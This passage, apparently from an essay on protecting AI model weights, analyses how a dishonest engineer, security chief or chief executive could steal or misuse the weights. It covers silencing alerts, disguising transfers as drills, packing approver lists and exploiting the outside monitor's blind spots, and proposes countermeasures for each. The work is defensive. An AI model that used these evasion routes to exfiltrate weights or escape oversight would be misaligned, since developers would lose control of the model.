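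Scafuro points out that when several people share a key, enough of them can collude to decrypt everything and leave no trace. A quorum for access to the weights therefore needs logs outside the approvers' control, and her scheme would add cryptographic evidence that doesn't depend on those logs.

Scafuro calls her construction "admittedly impractical", partly because of the constant refreshing. At one megabyte a second, a token would need more than eleven days to refresh a terabyte of weights once. The developer could instead encrypt the weights in the ordinary way and protect only the short key with her scheme. That would be much faster, but a single use would expose the whole model.

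Even a perfect version would only detect a theft, not prevent it. Scafuro intends it for companies with a reputation to lose, such as large cloud providers, and says it doesn't suit an unknown server with no accountability. An employee who plans to disappear with the weights is closer to the unknown server. The scheme also treats silence as approval, which is wrong here for the same reason that a delay with a veto fails when the person holding the veto is asleep. The developer could use the scheme for its backup copy, with an outside company holding the token, but should treat silence as a refusal.

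### An engineer, a security chief and a chief executive

Suppose first that the on-call engineer is dishonest. Acting alone, the engineer can cause an outage or move users to an older version that two colleagues have approved. Both actions set off alerts, and a second rollback that day needs an approver. The engineer can't access the weights. The worst realistic abuse is to restore the weakest approved version just before an accomplice uses it, so the list of approved versions should be short.

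The security chief is more dangerous because the security desk reports to them. A chief who wants to steal the weights can tell the desk to ignore an alert, describe the transfer as a drill, put friends on the approver list or raise the speed limit. The outside monitor still receives the alert and keeps its own list of planned drills. Changing the approvers, the alert recipients or the speed limit requires two approvers from outside the security team and a two-day wait, during which the monitor can raise objections with the board.

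The chief still knows how quickly the monitor usually responds and where it has no sensors. If the monitor can only phone the security desk, the chief can also stall it. The monitor therefore needs its own way to cut off weight transfers. That lets an outside firm interrupt the developer's work, but a mistaken interruption is easy to reverse.

The chief executive has no emergency account under this procedure. Joyner and colleagues warn against special accounts that let senior employees bypass revocation, because attackers want those accounts most. But the chief executive can still order the engineer to invoke emergency access. The engineer can obey an order to stop the model, at the loss of some service, but cannot act alone on an order to load weights on a private machine.

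The executive could then order the approvers to agree. If ten approvers all fear the same person, their approvals may be worth no more than one, which a calculation based only on whether they are asleep or busy would miss. Exporting weights therefore also requires approval from a non-executive director, whom the chief executive can't dismiss. With three directors on call, each reachable half the time, at least one will answer within ten minutes 87.5% of the time. A longer wait is acceptable because there are few urgent reasons to export weights when a second site is already prepared.

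The table is weaker against an executive who wants a filter loosened or weights loaded on a machine inside the company, because these actions need only two approvers and an executive could frighten both. Requiring a director's approval as well would give better protection but would bring board members into routine engineering. A compromise is to require it only when an executive makes or orders the request. The request form should record who ordered the action, and that person should be treated as the invoker and barred from approving or reviewing it. An engineer under pressure might leave the name out, so the monitor should also contact the engineer privately after any unusual request.

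The chief executive can still ask the board to change the procedure. A two-week wait before any change takes effect would give directors time to ask why, and would prevent the executive from changing the rules in the middle of an invented emergency. If the board still agrees after that, the procedure can't prevent the change.
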